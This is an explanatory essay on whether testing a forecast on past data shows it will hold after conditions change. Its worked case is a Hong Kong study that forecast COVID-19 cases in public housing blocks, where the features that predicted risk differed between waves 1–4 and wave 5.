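# Whether testing a forecast on past data shows it will hold after conditions change: COVID-19 predictors in Hong Kong buildings and the evaluation of AI systems before deployment

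## How a forecast is tested on past data, and what the test assumes

Forward-chaining validation tests a forecasting model on past data. The tester trains the model on records up to some date, scores its forecasts for the period just after, then moves the date forward and repeats. Economists, air-quality researchers and software companies use this method because it gives the model only the data a real forecaster would have had at the time. The result is an average error over past periods, which may not hold once conditions change. This uncertainty applies to a study of COVID-19 in Hong Kong public housing, where different predictors mattered in different waves of the epidemic, and to AI systems, which developers test before release and the public then uses under other conditions.

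A forecasting model predicts an outcome from features. For example, it might predict a household's electricity use tomorrow (the outcome) from yesterday's use, the temperature and the day of the week (the features). Training sets the model's internal numbers, such as the weight on temperature, so that its predictions fit the training data, a set of records containing both features and outcomes. A flexible model can closely fit random quirks in its training data, so a good fit there is weak evidence that it will predict other records well. The tester therefore measures the error on test data, which are records set aside from training. A common measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome.

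### Random folds and forward chaining

Suppose the data cover 100 weeks. In random k-fold validation with k = 5, the tester shuffles the weeks, splits them into five groups of twenty ("folds"), trains the model on four folds and scores it on the fifth. The tester repeats this until every fold has been the test, then averages the five scores. Every week is used for both training and testing, which makes good use of scarce data. But a model tested on week 30 has probably trained on weeks 29 and 31. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a comparison of models across 38 houses, rejects random splitting because the model would learn from days later than the ones in its test. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to such tests, adds that shuffling changes the task from forecasting to filling in missing values.

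Forward chaining keeps the weeks in order. The tester might train a model on weeks 1 to 52 and forecast weeks 53 to 56. Week 52 is then the forecast origin, the last date whose data the model may use. The horizon is how far past the origin a forecast reaches, here one to four weeks. The tester records the errors, moves the origin to week 56, forecasts weeks 57 to 60, and continues in four-week steps until a final round with the origin at week 96. Each of the twelve rounds tests the model on weeks later than any in its training data. Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation* gives "rolling-origin cross-validation" as another name for the procedure, and researchers who work with data streams call it prequential evaluation.

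At the second origin, the tester has to decide how much history to keep. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) describes the two usual choices. An expanding window keeps its starting point, so if the first window covers $[0, w]$ and the origin moves forward by $s$ steps, the second covers $[0, w+s]$, here weeks 1 to 56. A sliding window keeps its length, so the second covers $[s, w+s]$, here weeks 5 to 56. Expanding windows suit short series because they discard no records, while sliding windows suit series whose oldest records no longer resemble the present.

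A tester can also choose not to retrain the model. Tashman's 2000 review distinguishes updating a model, which means giving it new data as inputs, from recalibrating it, which means refitting its coefficients. A frozen model is updated but not recalibrated. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, machine-learning models commonly run frozen for a time and are retrained only occasionally. A test score from a model refitted every month therefore does not show how well that model would perform after a year without refitting.

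Such tests can produce very large numbers of forecasts. The household electricity study set 48 origins a week apart between June 2024 and June 2025 and forecast the next 30 days from each one for all 38 houses, for a total of 54,720 forecasts per model configuration. But the 30-day windows overlap heavily and all fall within about one year, so a change that had not reached those houses by June 2025 could not affect the results.

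The rule about dates applies to every input to a forecast, and it is easy to break by accident. Rescaling a whole series before splitting it lets later values influence earlier ones. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* also describes a one-day-ahead model that needs summary figures for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it predicts.

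Random folds can be the better choice when a series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart stay constant over time. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) used the first 70% of each of 62 real series to estimate a model's error by eleven methods, then compared those estimates with the model's actual error on the remaining 30%. On the half of the series that were stationary, random k-fold had the best average rank of all the methods. On the 31 non-stationary series it was among the worst, and the most accurate estimates came from holdouts, which train on one stretch of the series and test on the next, rather than from the stricter forms of forward chaining. Over the whole collection, the k-fold methods tended to underestimate the error and the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate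 it, which is the safer mistake for someone about to rely on a forecast.

### What the time-ordered test gets right

Forward chaining has two clear merits: it keeps later data out of training, and it makes the tester repeat the forecaster's actual routine at many dates instead of one. A study of air pollution shows how much the second can matter. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, worked with daily readings of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, from one monitoring station in Elche in south-eastern Spain. They compared two models. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees and can fit complicated patterns. SARIMA is an older statistical model that combines recent values and a seasonal cycle in a linear formula. Each had to beat a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that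 a model must outdo to be useful. Their benchmark was persistence, the forecast that the coming days will match the latest observed value. They measured skill at horizon $h$ as

$$\text{skill}(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error at } h}{\text{persistence error at } h},$$

so that a positive number means an improvement on persistence and a negative number means the model did worse.

García Crespi and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023. Its skill was positive at every horizon from one to seven days, between 0.231 and 0.299. They then moved the forecast origin forward month by month from 2020 to 2023. In these tests, XGBoost's mean skill one day ahead was −0.192, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 monthly tests. It was clearly ahead of persistence only at five to seven days. SARIMA's mean skill was positive at all seven horizons,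 from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six, and higher than XGBoost's at each one.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The single-split results cover only XGBoost, so they give the impression that it was the model to choose but don't show that it beat SARIMA. The two tests also cover different years, which may explain some of the gap between their results. All the data come from one station in Elche, and the paper reports no significance tests. Even so, a model that looked dependable in one test year failed, in most months of a longer test, to improve on using the last reading as the next day's forecast.

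The rule about dates is harder to keep with time-series foundation models, a newer kind of model that is trained once on an enormous collection of series and then forecasts others without further training. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 of these models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Avoiding shared datasets does not solve the problem, because series from the same months move together. A model trained on the German DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash can reproduce the shape of the crash when asked to forecast the American S&P 500 over the same period. Meyer and colleagues warn that such leaks make scores too optimistic, and they cite cases of overlap between training and test data in which test scores were more than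 50% better.

Training on data from the test period can make a model's test results worse rather than better. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a study of this "look-ahead bias", found that it mostly did so for five financial forecasting models. Each model exists in separate versions trained on data up to the end of successive years. For a forecast beginning in 2010, for example, the study compared the version trained on data through 2009 with those trained on data through 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving all of them the same price history as input. On the American stock market, with training on American firms, the later versions had the larger error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median increase in error was 5.94% of the mean squared error of a simple benchmark, the historical average return. One extra year of training data from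 before the start of the forecast reduced the error by 0.72 points on average, while the first extra year from after the start increased it by 5.65.

With worldwide training data, the median change was instead a gain of 1.37 points, and 12 of the 20 combinations improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations learned from a later market may fit an earlier one less well. They trained each yearly version from scratch, so their comparison is between two whole models and does not isolate the effect of the added year. Most of the language models in *DatedGPT* (2026), by contrast, gained from training text written after the forecast date. The return on a portfolio built from one model's signals rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A forecast that uses later data breaks the rule whether its score rises or falls, and the size and direction of the effect have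 to be measured in each case.

### Kinds of change, and scores for predictors

Keeping the future out of training protects a test against one error. It offers no protection against a future that differs from the whole of the past. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, which economists call a structural break. To say what kind of change has happened, statisticians split the joint distribution of features $X$ and outcome $Y$ into two factors, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does:

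$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X).$$

The factor $P(X)$ describes how often each combination of features occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes which outcomes follow from given features. In a covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In a concept shift, also known as concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For a model that forecasts electricity use from temperature, a run of hot summers is a covariate shift because hot days become more common. It is a concept shift if households install better insulation and then use a different amount of electricity at the same temperature. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers that may sort the same articles differently into local and world news, because the right label depends on where the newspaper is.

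Textbook definitions of concept shift usually hold $P(X)$ fixed, but $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can change together, and sometimes the two changes can't be separated. If the new features lie outside the range of the old ones, such as temperatures above any on record, past data don't show how those features related to the outcome, so there is no old relation to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this situation and proposes a replacement.

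Researchers often look for signs of change in the features a model relies on. A feature importance score measures how much a model's predictions, or their accuracy, depend on one feature. Testing each feature alone can give misleading scores because features overlap and interact. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", in which "not" conveys little alone but reverses the meaning of the rest.

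The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could enter the model. For each order, the analyst notes how much the result changes at the moment the feature enters, and the average of those changes is the feature's score. With $p$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

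Here $S$ is any group of features without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the result from the features in $S$ alone. The difference in square brackets is what $j$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose that temperature alone reduces a model's error by 6 units, yesterday's consumption alone reduces it by 4, and the two together reduce it by 8. Temperature reduces the error by 6 if it is added first and by 8 − 4 = 4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Consumption reduces the error by 4 if it is added first and by 8 − 6 = 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values sum to 8, the total reduction. Shapley values sum to the total reduction for any number of features.

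Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the idea with SHAP, a method that gives each feature a value for a single prediction. For a linear model, this value is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its mean (*Beyond Demographic Parity*, 2023). The same dataset can produce different Shapley values, depending on how they are calculated. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes versions that retrain the model for every subset of features, versions that keep one model fixed, and several ways of switching a feature "off".

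### From past error to future error

Practitioners use forward chaining to make claims about a forecast's future accuracy. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecasting library that LinkedIn has used in more than twenty applications, from revenue targets to server capacity. The paper recommends a large number of splits, test periods that together cover at least a year when the data are daily, and a test length that matches the horizon in real use. It states that the average error over all the splits "provides a reliable estimate of the future forecast error".

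That sentence includes no condition, although the same paper's introduction lists COVID-19 among the shocks that change underlying dynamics. Greykite's main algorithm also searches for points where a trend or seasonal pattern has changed, which helps once the change has appeared in the data. Clark and McCracken (2010) are more cautious in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, a survey of the statistical theory behind such tests. A forecaster would like to know the expected error of the next forecast, but they write that this is usually impossible, taken at face value, because nobody knows the probability distribution of future outcomes. The forecaster therefore averages the squared errors of earlier forecasts "with the hope" that the average is informative.

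The central result in the theory they survey, which comes from work by the economist Kenneth West, gives conditions under which the hope is justified. If the forecast errors are stationary and some milder technical conditions hold, the average past error approaches the expected error, with a margin that the forecaster can calculate. A regime change breaks the stationarity assumption. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) reports that models that learn from many series at once can keep their accuracy with less frequent retraining under a similar condition, when the process behind the data "remains relatively stable".

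The gap can be written as an identity. Let $E_{\text{before}}$ be a model's expected error under the conditions of the test and $E_{\text{after}}$ its expected error under the conditions that follow. Then

$$E_{\text{after}} = E_{\text{before}} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever difference the change makes. This is true by definition, so the interest lies in what a tester can find out about each term. More splits bring the measured average closer to $E_{\text{before}}$. They contribute nothing on $\Delta$, because two different futures can follow exactly the same history, one in which the old relation continues and one in which it breaks, and forward chaining on that history gives the same score in both cases. Past data alone therefore put no limit on $\Delta$. (For an error rate there is the trivial limit that a model cannot be wrong more than 100% of the time; squared error has not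 even that.) To certify a forecast, in the sense of justifying the claim that its error after a given date will be no worse than its error in the test, one has to show that $\Delta$ is zero or negative. That takes an assumption about how conditions can change, and bounds on error under change all start from one.

In a simple example, the outcome follows $y = bx + \text{noise}$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. A model trained while $b = 1$ learns that slope and forecasts $\hat{y} = x$, so its mean squared error is the noise variance, 0.25. The benchmark, which always forecasts zero, has an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If $b$ then falls to 0.2 while the distribution of $x$ stays the same, the change is a pure concept shift. The frozen model's slope is now off by 0.8, so its error rises to 0.8² + 0.25 = 0.89, while the benchmark's error falls to 0.2² + 0.25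 = 0.29.

| Mean squared error | Model with slope 1 | Always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change ($b = 1$) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| After the change ($b = 0.2$) | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Average of ten equal test periods, the last one after the change | 0.314 | 1.154 |

Before the change the model's error is a fifth of the benchmark's, and afterwards it is three times as large. Every test period before the change would have given an error of about 0.25, whether there were ten or a thousand. A covariate shift of similar size would not have increased this model's error. If the variance of $x$ rose to 4 and the slope stayed at 1, the error would still be 0.25, because the model has the relation right for all values of $x$. The same shift could increase the error of a model that is only approximately right over the old range of $x$.

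The last row of the table covers a test that includes data from after the change. If one of ten equal periods falls after the change and the tester does not refit the model, the average error is (9 × 0.25 + 0.89) / 10 = 0.314. This average suggests that the model has become slightly less accurate but is still much better than its benchmark, even though the benchmark is much more accurate in the only period that resembles the present. Listing the scores by period would make the break obvious. Clark and McCracken describe a cruder version of this precaution, in which researchers test two periods separately, such as 1977 to 1989 and 1990 to 2003, and compare the results.

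How much refitting helps depends on the window. After the tenth period, an expanding window holds nine parts old data to one part new, so the fitted slope is about 0.92. The error in the next period is about 0.77, still far worse than forecasting zero. A sliding window that covers only the tenth period recovers the slope of 0.2 and brings the error back to about 0.25, apart from the extra uncertainty of a smaller sample. Both methods need data from after the change, so the first forecasts under the new conditions come from the old model, with its error of 0.89.

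## Which dates the Hong Kong housing study tested

Researchers with records from before and after a change can measure its effect on a forecast by training a model on the earlier records and scoring it on the later ones. Hong Kong's COVID-19 records allow this because the city had four small waves of infection in 2020 and 2021, then a far larger fifth wave that began at the end of December 2021. Leung, Guan and colleagues (2024) modelled both periods in *Deep Learning Approach to Forecasting COVID-19 Cases in Residential Buildings* and found that different features mattered in each, but they ran their forward-chaining test entirely within the fifth wave.

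### The buildings and the two models

The team began with 360 public housing blocks in three neighbouring districts, which the paper calls A, B and C. It dropped 15 blocks designed for older people or other special uses, which left 189 in District A, 117 in B and 39 in C, or 345 in total. Most are towers, and the average height is 29 floors in District A, 24 in B and 22 in C. The government published the date and home address of each confirmed infection, so the team could count cases in each building.

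The features came from several public sources. Housing records gave the number of flats, floors, corridors and lifts. Maps gave distances to clinics, markets and parks. The census gave ages, incomes, occupations and working hours, variously for the building, its estate (a group of buildings) or the surrounding planning area. All these features stay fixed in the data, so a tower has the same number of lifts in January 2020 and July 2022, and each census figure has one value throughout. Leung, Guan and colleagues (2024) found no change in such features up to July 2022 in a companion study of waiting times at one hospital, *Analyzing the Variations in Emergency Department Boarding and Testing the Transferability*.

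The team collected its map distances in July 2022, the last month of the forecasting test. Strictly, this breaks the rule that a forecast may use only data available when it is made, but the walking distance to the nearest market is unlikely to have contained information about later infections.

The forecasting system consists of two neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of calculations that take weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights. The first network uses only a building's fixed features to estimate whether the building belongs in a high-risk or a low-risk group, defined by a cutoff in its total cases over the period. Each feature enters through its own input layer. The network then joins the features describing the building, the estate and the planning area, so its structure reflects how households are grouped into buildings and buildings into neighbourhoods.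 Leung and colleagues trained it separately for each district and each period.

They then calculated Shapley values for the features and combined them into a "composite Shapley value", but they give no formula for it. Shapley values can be added together, so the natural guess is a sum, which would give a single number for how strongly a building's features push it towards the high-risk group.

The second network, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), makes the forecasts. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier steps. Leung and colleagues ran a base version that received only the building's past case counts and a full version that also received the composite score. Comparing the two shows what the building features add to a forecast based on case history.

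### The calendar

The study's dates, arranged in order, are as follows.

| Dates | Use in the study |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2020 to 21 May 2021 | Waves 1–4: training and ten-fold testing of the first network |
| 22 May to 23 December 2021 | Quiet period, not modelled |
| 24 December 2021 to 21 May 2022 | Wave 5: training and ten-fold testing of the first network, and training data for the first forward chain |
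| 22 May to 4 June 2022 | Test window of the first chain |
| 5 to 18 June 2022 | Test window of the second chain |
| 19 June to 9 July 2022 | No stated test |
| 10 to 23 July 2022 | Test window of the third chain |

The first chain trains on data from 24 December 2021 to 21 May 2022 and forecasts the next two weeks. The second adds those two weeks to its training data and forecasts the two weeks after that. The training window keeps expanding this way, always starting on 24 December 2021. The last test day is 23 July 2022, when the study's data end. Every chain therefore trains and tests on wave 5. Leung and colleagues did not test a model trained on waves 1–4 on wave 5, and no forecast spans the quiet months between waves 4 and 5.

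It is unclear when the third chain's training data ended. Leung and colleagues describe a 14-day test window that ends on 23 July, so it must begin on 10 July, three weeks after the second window closes. If the third chain trained on data up to 9 July, it trained on those three weeks and no chain was tested on them. If its training data stopped on 18 June, it had to forecast three to five weeks ahead, much further than the horizons the paper gives.

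A note to the paper's diagram suggests another explanation. It sets a "lead time" of 7 days, which added to the longest horizon of 14 days makes 21, the length of the gap. The windows may list the days on which forecasts were due to start, though the paper does not say so. If they do, the third window runs from 19 June to 2 July, and the outcomes needed to score it run to 23 July. The data stay inside wave 5 on any of these readings, so the third chain tested the same side of the change however far ahead it forecast.

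Leung and colleagues calculated the composite building score once, from cases up to 21 May 2022, and used it in all three chains. They gave the forecasting network a longer, more recent case history in each successive chain. No case from the test windows could influence the score, which is a strength of the design. The score was nine weeks old by the last test day.

### How well the first network sorted buildings

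The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-risk building a higher risk than a randomly chosen low-risk one. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks the buildings by risk. If infections doubled in every building and the same buildings stayed in the high-risk group, a model's AUC would not change, even if its forecasts of the number of cases were far too low.

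For the ten-fold test of the first network, Leung and colleagues made random folds from the buildings of a district rather than from dates.

| Average ten-fold AUC | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves 1–4 | .95 | .92 | .87 |
| Wave 5, to 21 May 2022 | .91 | .94 | .95 |

These scores are high in both periods, which shows that fixed features of a building and its residents can largely separate high-risk towers from low-risk ones. But the test and training buildings share the same dates. The wave 5 row shows that a network trained on wave 5 outcomes in most of a district's buildings can infer the outcomes in the rest, which involves no forecast.

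The folds are also less independent than they look, because buildings on one estate share all their estate-level features, and the average estate in the study has seven to nine buildings. A random split will usually put some of an estate's buildings in training and others in the test, which helps the network in the same way as shuffling a time series.

District C also has only 39 buildings, so each fold, a tenth of them, contains about four. Four buildings form at most four pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk building, so ranking one pair in the wrong order can lower a fold's AUC by .25 or more. In waves 1–4, the scores on unseen buildings are higher than those on the training data (.90, .90 and .72), although training scores are normally higher. Leung and colleagues do not explain this, and they chose the case cutoffs to maximise performance in training, so small differences between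 the AUCs in the table deserve little weight.

### What the forward chains found

In the forward chains, the team forecast cases in each district over horizons of 3, 7 and 14 days. The version with the composite score reached higher peak performance than the version with case history alone, and did so in fewer epochs (passes through the training data). The 7-day horizon consistently gave the best results. At 14 days in District C, the version with the composite score did no better than the version with case history alone, or did worse.

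The paper shows these results only as curves in a figure, with no AUCs in the text or in a table. An earlier account of the work, *Standardizing the Human-Trust Driven, Multi-Sourcing Data Integration, and Deep Learning Approach* (Leung, Guan and colleagues, 2023), reports an average AUC above 0.95 at the 7-day horizon. That is a very good score, but the abstract gives no matching figure for case history alone, so it doesn't show how much the building features added. They would have added a great deal if case history alone scored 0.80, but almost nothing if it scored 0.94.

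Two details of the comparison could make the results look better than they are. Leung and colleagues compare the networks at the peak of their curves. If the curves come from the test windows, choosing the peak uses test outcomes to decide when to stop training, which a forecaster working in June 2022 could not have done. They also compare the two versions only with each other, not with a simple benchmark like persistence in the Elche air-quality study. For the towers, an equivalent benchmark would assume that the buildings with the most cases last week will have the most next week, and it may well be hard to beat over seven days.

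### What changed in Hong Kong during the test

Conditions can change within a single wave, and good scores on a test that spans such a change are stronger evidence that a forecast will hold when conditions change again. Conditions in Hong Kong changed between 22 May and 23 July 2022, most visibly in the number of infections.

The training period contained a huge peak and its decline. Daily local cases stayed below 20 until 21 January 2022, passed 70,000 on several days around the start of March and fell below 500 by 24 April, according to *Resurgence of Omicron BA.2 in SARS-CoV-2 infection-naive Hong Kong*, a genetic study of the wave. *228 virus cases reported* (2022), the government's notice for 21 May, the last day of training for the first chain, lists 228 new cases, 16 of them imported. The Centre for Health Protection's notice for 22 July, *CHP investigates locally acquired SARS-CoV-2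 virus cases with 1 522 cases*, lists 4,090 local cases, about nineteen times as many as two months earlier. The networks had to forecast a new rise from a trough, although their training data included one earlier rise.

The definition of a case also changed on the third day of the second test window. Residents had been able to report their own positive rapid tests, and officials suspected that some declared false results to avoid the restrictions of the vaccine pass, which limited entry to restaurants and other premises. Health officials put the share of false positives at 15 to 25 percent, according to RTHK's *CHP changes Covid caseload reporting* (2022), and from 7 June they counted a rapid test only after a laboratory test had confirmed it. The new rule would affect a ranking of buildings only if false reports were more common in some towers than in others. The training data already contained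 a larger change in the definition, made when officials began counting rapid tests in late February.

Public health rules changed less. The government relaxed its social distancing rules on 21 April and again on 19 May. The second relaxation came two days before the first chain's training data end, so most of its effect fell in the test period. The government then cancelled a planned third relaxation. On 14 June it announced that it would keep most existing rules and require a negative rapid test for entry to bars and nightclubs from 16 June (*Government suitably adjusts social distancing measures*). From 15 July, people isolating at home had to wear electronic wristbands (*Using tech to combat epidemic*, 2022). None of these measures altered daily life as much as the closures earlier in the wave. The networks had no direct information about any of them, which Leung and colleagues list among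 the study's limitations, along with the lack of data on virus variants.

The dominant variant did not change until weeks after the test's last forecast. Wave 5 began with BA.2.2, a branch of the Omicron variant. In *Transmission Patterns of Co-Circulation of Omicron Sub-Lineages in Hong Kong SAR, China*, Chow, Long and colleagues (2024) used 4,684 virus samples to trace its replacement by the more transmissible BA.5, which began to expand in June. In July, when the test was nearly over, health officials put BA.5 and the related BA.4 together at less than 1% of cases (The Standard, *HK sees 2992 Covid cases*). The figure was about 10% on 7 August (*BA.5 may become main strain in HK* (2022)) and 60.7% of local samples in the week to 2 September (Centre for Health Protection, *CHP investigates locally acquired SARS-CoV-2 virus cases with 2 682 cases*). A test extended to September would have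 covered the change.

The wave numbers are a poor guide here because sources disagree on them. In June 2022 Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, said it was too early to speak of a sixth wave, as Cheng, Ting and Cheung reported in *Coronavirus*. In September officials were still counting deaths as part of the fifth, while Chow and colleagues call the September peak the sixth. More important for the housing study, the test covered a steep rise in infections under much the same variant and rules as the end of its training period. That made it a harder test than a flat stretch of the epidemic would have been, but the change was still much smaller than the one between the study's two periods. Mefsin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant*, count 9,403 local cases in the first four waves together and more than a million in the fifth by 21 May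 2022.

### What the study claims

Leung and colleagues conclude that the relative importance of the features "significantly forecasted" case counts seven days ahead while the epidemic was resurging. The text reports no statistical test to support "significantly", but the rest of the conclusion matches what they did. They tested the forecasts during the resurgence, and the seven-day horizon worked best.

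Their discussion goes further, describing fixed features as adding value "over a two-week horizon across different periods and geographical areas". The 14-day result in District C counts against the two-week claim, and the different periods are three short windows within nine weeks of one wave. They also expect the findings to apply to other regions with dense high-rise housing, which they did not test. Using the study as evidence about forecasts for the next wave would be an even larger extrapolation.

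In medical statistics, internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its training data, and *temporal validation* tests it on data from a later time. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes cross-validation as internal validation and rates temporal validation as a weak form of external validation. The ten-fold AUCs come from internal validation, while the forward chains are temporal validation on the same buildings a very short time later.

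### The missing test

Testing whether the first network's predictions hold after a change of regime would mean taking the network as trained on waves 1–4 and scoring it on wave 5 without retraining it. This needs no new data, because Leung and colleagues already had the trained network and the wave 5 case counts for the same 345 buildings. They could have used the network to rank the buildings by risk, based only on data up to 21 May 2021, and compared that ranking with infections from December onward.

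To measure how much accuracy the frozen network loses when conditions change, they would also need to compare it with a refitted network on the same unseen buildings. In each of ten rounds, they would train the frozen network on the waves 1–4 cases of nine tenths of the buildings and the refitted network on the wave 5 cases of those same buildings, then use both to rank the remaining tenth by wave 5 risk. The refitted network's AUC should be close to the .91, .94 and .95 that the study reports. The frozen network's AUC could be almost as high, near 0.5, or even below 0.5 if the towers that were safest in the early waves became the most dangerous. The study doesn't rule out any of these results, because each of its AUCs comes from a network trained and tested in the same period.

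The design would have an unusual advantage because the buildings and their recorded features are identical in both periods, so $P(X)$ has not changed and there is no covariate shift. Any loss of accuracy beyond chance would come from a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, a concept shift. The researchers would have caused part of that shift themselves, since they set the cutoff for a high-risk building at one case in the early waves and 105 in wave 5. Comparing the frozen ranking directly with each building's wave 5 case count would avoid the second cutoff, though the network would still have been trained with the first.

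The test would be harsher for the second network, because it had learned from case histories made up almost entirely of zeros and would have to forecast from counts far outside its training data. Over the sixteen months of waves 1–4, the median building had one case in Districts A and B and none in District C. By 21 May 2022, the wave 5 medians were 221, 140 and 183. A fairer test of the building features would add the composite score from waves 1–4 to a network that keeps learning from new cases, and measure whether this would have improved forecasts in January and February 2022, when a list of high-risk towers would have been most useful. The companion hospital study did move models between waves, but Leung and colleagues first fine-tuned them on data from the new period, so those models were not frozen.

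Even if the model did well, the missing test would measure $\Delta$, the difference a change makes to a model's error, for only one change in one city. The three districts would not count as three separate changes, because the same variant reached them in the same weeks under the same rules. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that success in one new setting does not make a model valid in general, and recommends testing across many places and times.

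## Why different predictors mattered in different Hong Kong waves

Leung and colleagues compared the features that mattered most in waves 1–4 with those that mattered most in wave 5, but they did not test whether a network trained on the early waves could forecast wave 5. The top features in waves 1–4 mostly described the residents, such as their incomes and working hours, while those in wave 5 mostly described the building, such as its numbers of flats, floors and lifts. The outcome that the networks predicted also changed, so the comparison does not by itself show that the virus had begun to spread in a different way.

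### The ranking table

The team ranked the features in each of its six networks, one per district and period, by Shapley value. The top 20 features in each network earned points, from 20 for the first down to 1 for the twentieth. The team added up each feature's points across the three districts in each period, so a feature could score at most 60, and all the scores in a period sum to 630.

The number of flats, for example, ranked first in all three districts in wave 5, so it scored 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 points. In waves 1–4 it ranked second in District A and first in District B but was outside the top 20 in District C, so it scored 19 + 20 + 0 = 39 points.

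| Feature | Points, waves 1–4 | Points, wave 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flats | 39 | 60 |
| Maximum flats per floor | 10 | 50 |
| Number of floors | 0 | 46 |
| Number of corridors | 0 | 45 |
| Non-working population | 23 | 44 |
| Number of lifts | 17 | 41 |
| Weekly working hours, lower quartile | 32 | 0 |
| Monthly income, upper quartile (without foreign domestic helpers) | 31 | 0 |
| Share of residents under 15 | 24 | 0 |

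Only 16 of the 70 features in the full table scored in both periods. The number of flats and the non-working population scored well both times. The number of flats had the highest score of any feature in waves 1–4 too, although features of the residents together accounted for about three quarters of the points.

### The explanation from the virus and daily life

Leung and colleagues attribute the change to conditions in wave 5. The Omicron variant was more infectious, so people who went out were more likely to bring the virus home. Stricter rules kept their neighbours at home for longer, in closed spaces where they could catch it. Features that bring households into contact, like shared lifts and corridors, therefore mattered more than residents' jobs and incomes.

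Leung and colleagues suggest that vaccination also mattered, because a building with many vaccinated residents needs more infections before enough virus accumulates for its layout to make a difference. By April 2022, 80% of the population had received a second dose and 41% a third, according to *Understanding the impact of rapid antigen tests on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*.

A real change in the predictors is plausible, because other researchers found one between the earlier waves. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The fine-scale associations between socioeconomic status, density, functionality, and spread of COVID-19*, divided Hong Kong into 214 neighbourhoods and looked for features associated with more cases per resident. In waves 1 and 2, local infections were more common in higher-income neighbourhoods. In wave 3, they were more common where the median monthly income was below about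 HK$15,400 and less common where it was above about HK$24,000. The outcome measure was the same in each wave, so a change of outcome cannot explain the reversal.

Waves 1 and 2 had only 391 local cases, so the evidence for them is limited. Zhang and colleagues also ran their search ten times on each dataset and kept the run that found the most rules for high case rates, which favours striking patterns. Even so, the housing study pools all four early waves, so any effects that reversed between them could partly cancel out in its early ranking.

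Evidence on infections inside buildings gives less support to Leung and colleagues' explanation. *Residential clustering of COVID-19 cases and efficiency of building-wide compulsory testing notices* (Young, Yang and colleagues, 2022) grouped local cases across the city up to 15 February 2022 by home address. It found an average of 2.3 cases per affected building in waves 1–4 and 2.1 for Omicron. One would expect a higher average for Omicron if it spread much more readily between neighbours.

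Residents of buildings under lockdown tested positive more often in wave 5 (0.35%) than in wave 4 (0.04%). Young and colleagues attribute this to the greater spread of the virus through the city. They also cite estimates that vertical transmission in high-rise buildings caused 0.1% of local cases near the end of wave 4 and 0.9% by the end of wave 5. This share increased greatly but remained very small, though the estimates do not cover every kind of contact between neighbours.

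Buildings may have played a larger role than these figures indicate. Young and colleagues' records stop about two weeks before the peak of wave 5. The records include home addresses for only 64% of Omicron cases, compared with 86% of earlier cases, and the missing addresses lower the Omicron count per building. Young and colleagues also describe an outbreak at the Kwai Chung Estate in January 2022 that infected 280, 95 and 17 residents of three blocks. Omicron could therefore spread through a tower, but outbreaks of that size were rare up to mid-February.

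### From one case to 105

Another possible explanation is that the threshold for calling a building high-risk rose from one case in waves 1–4 to 105 in wave 5. Young and colleagues found that 1,932 of the 3,690 affected buildings in waves 1–4, or 52%, had only one reported case, and just eight had more than fifteen. The infected resident in a one-case building may well have caught the virus at work or on the way there, so residents' jobs and working hours could plausibly have helped to predict such cases.

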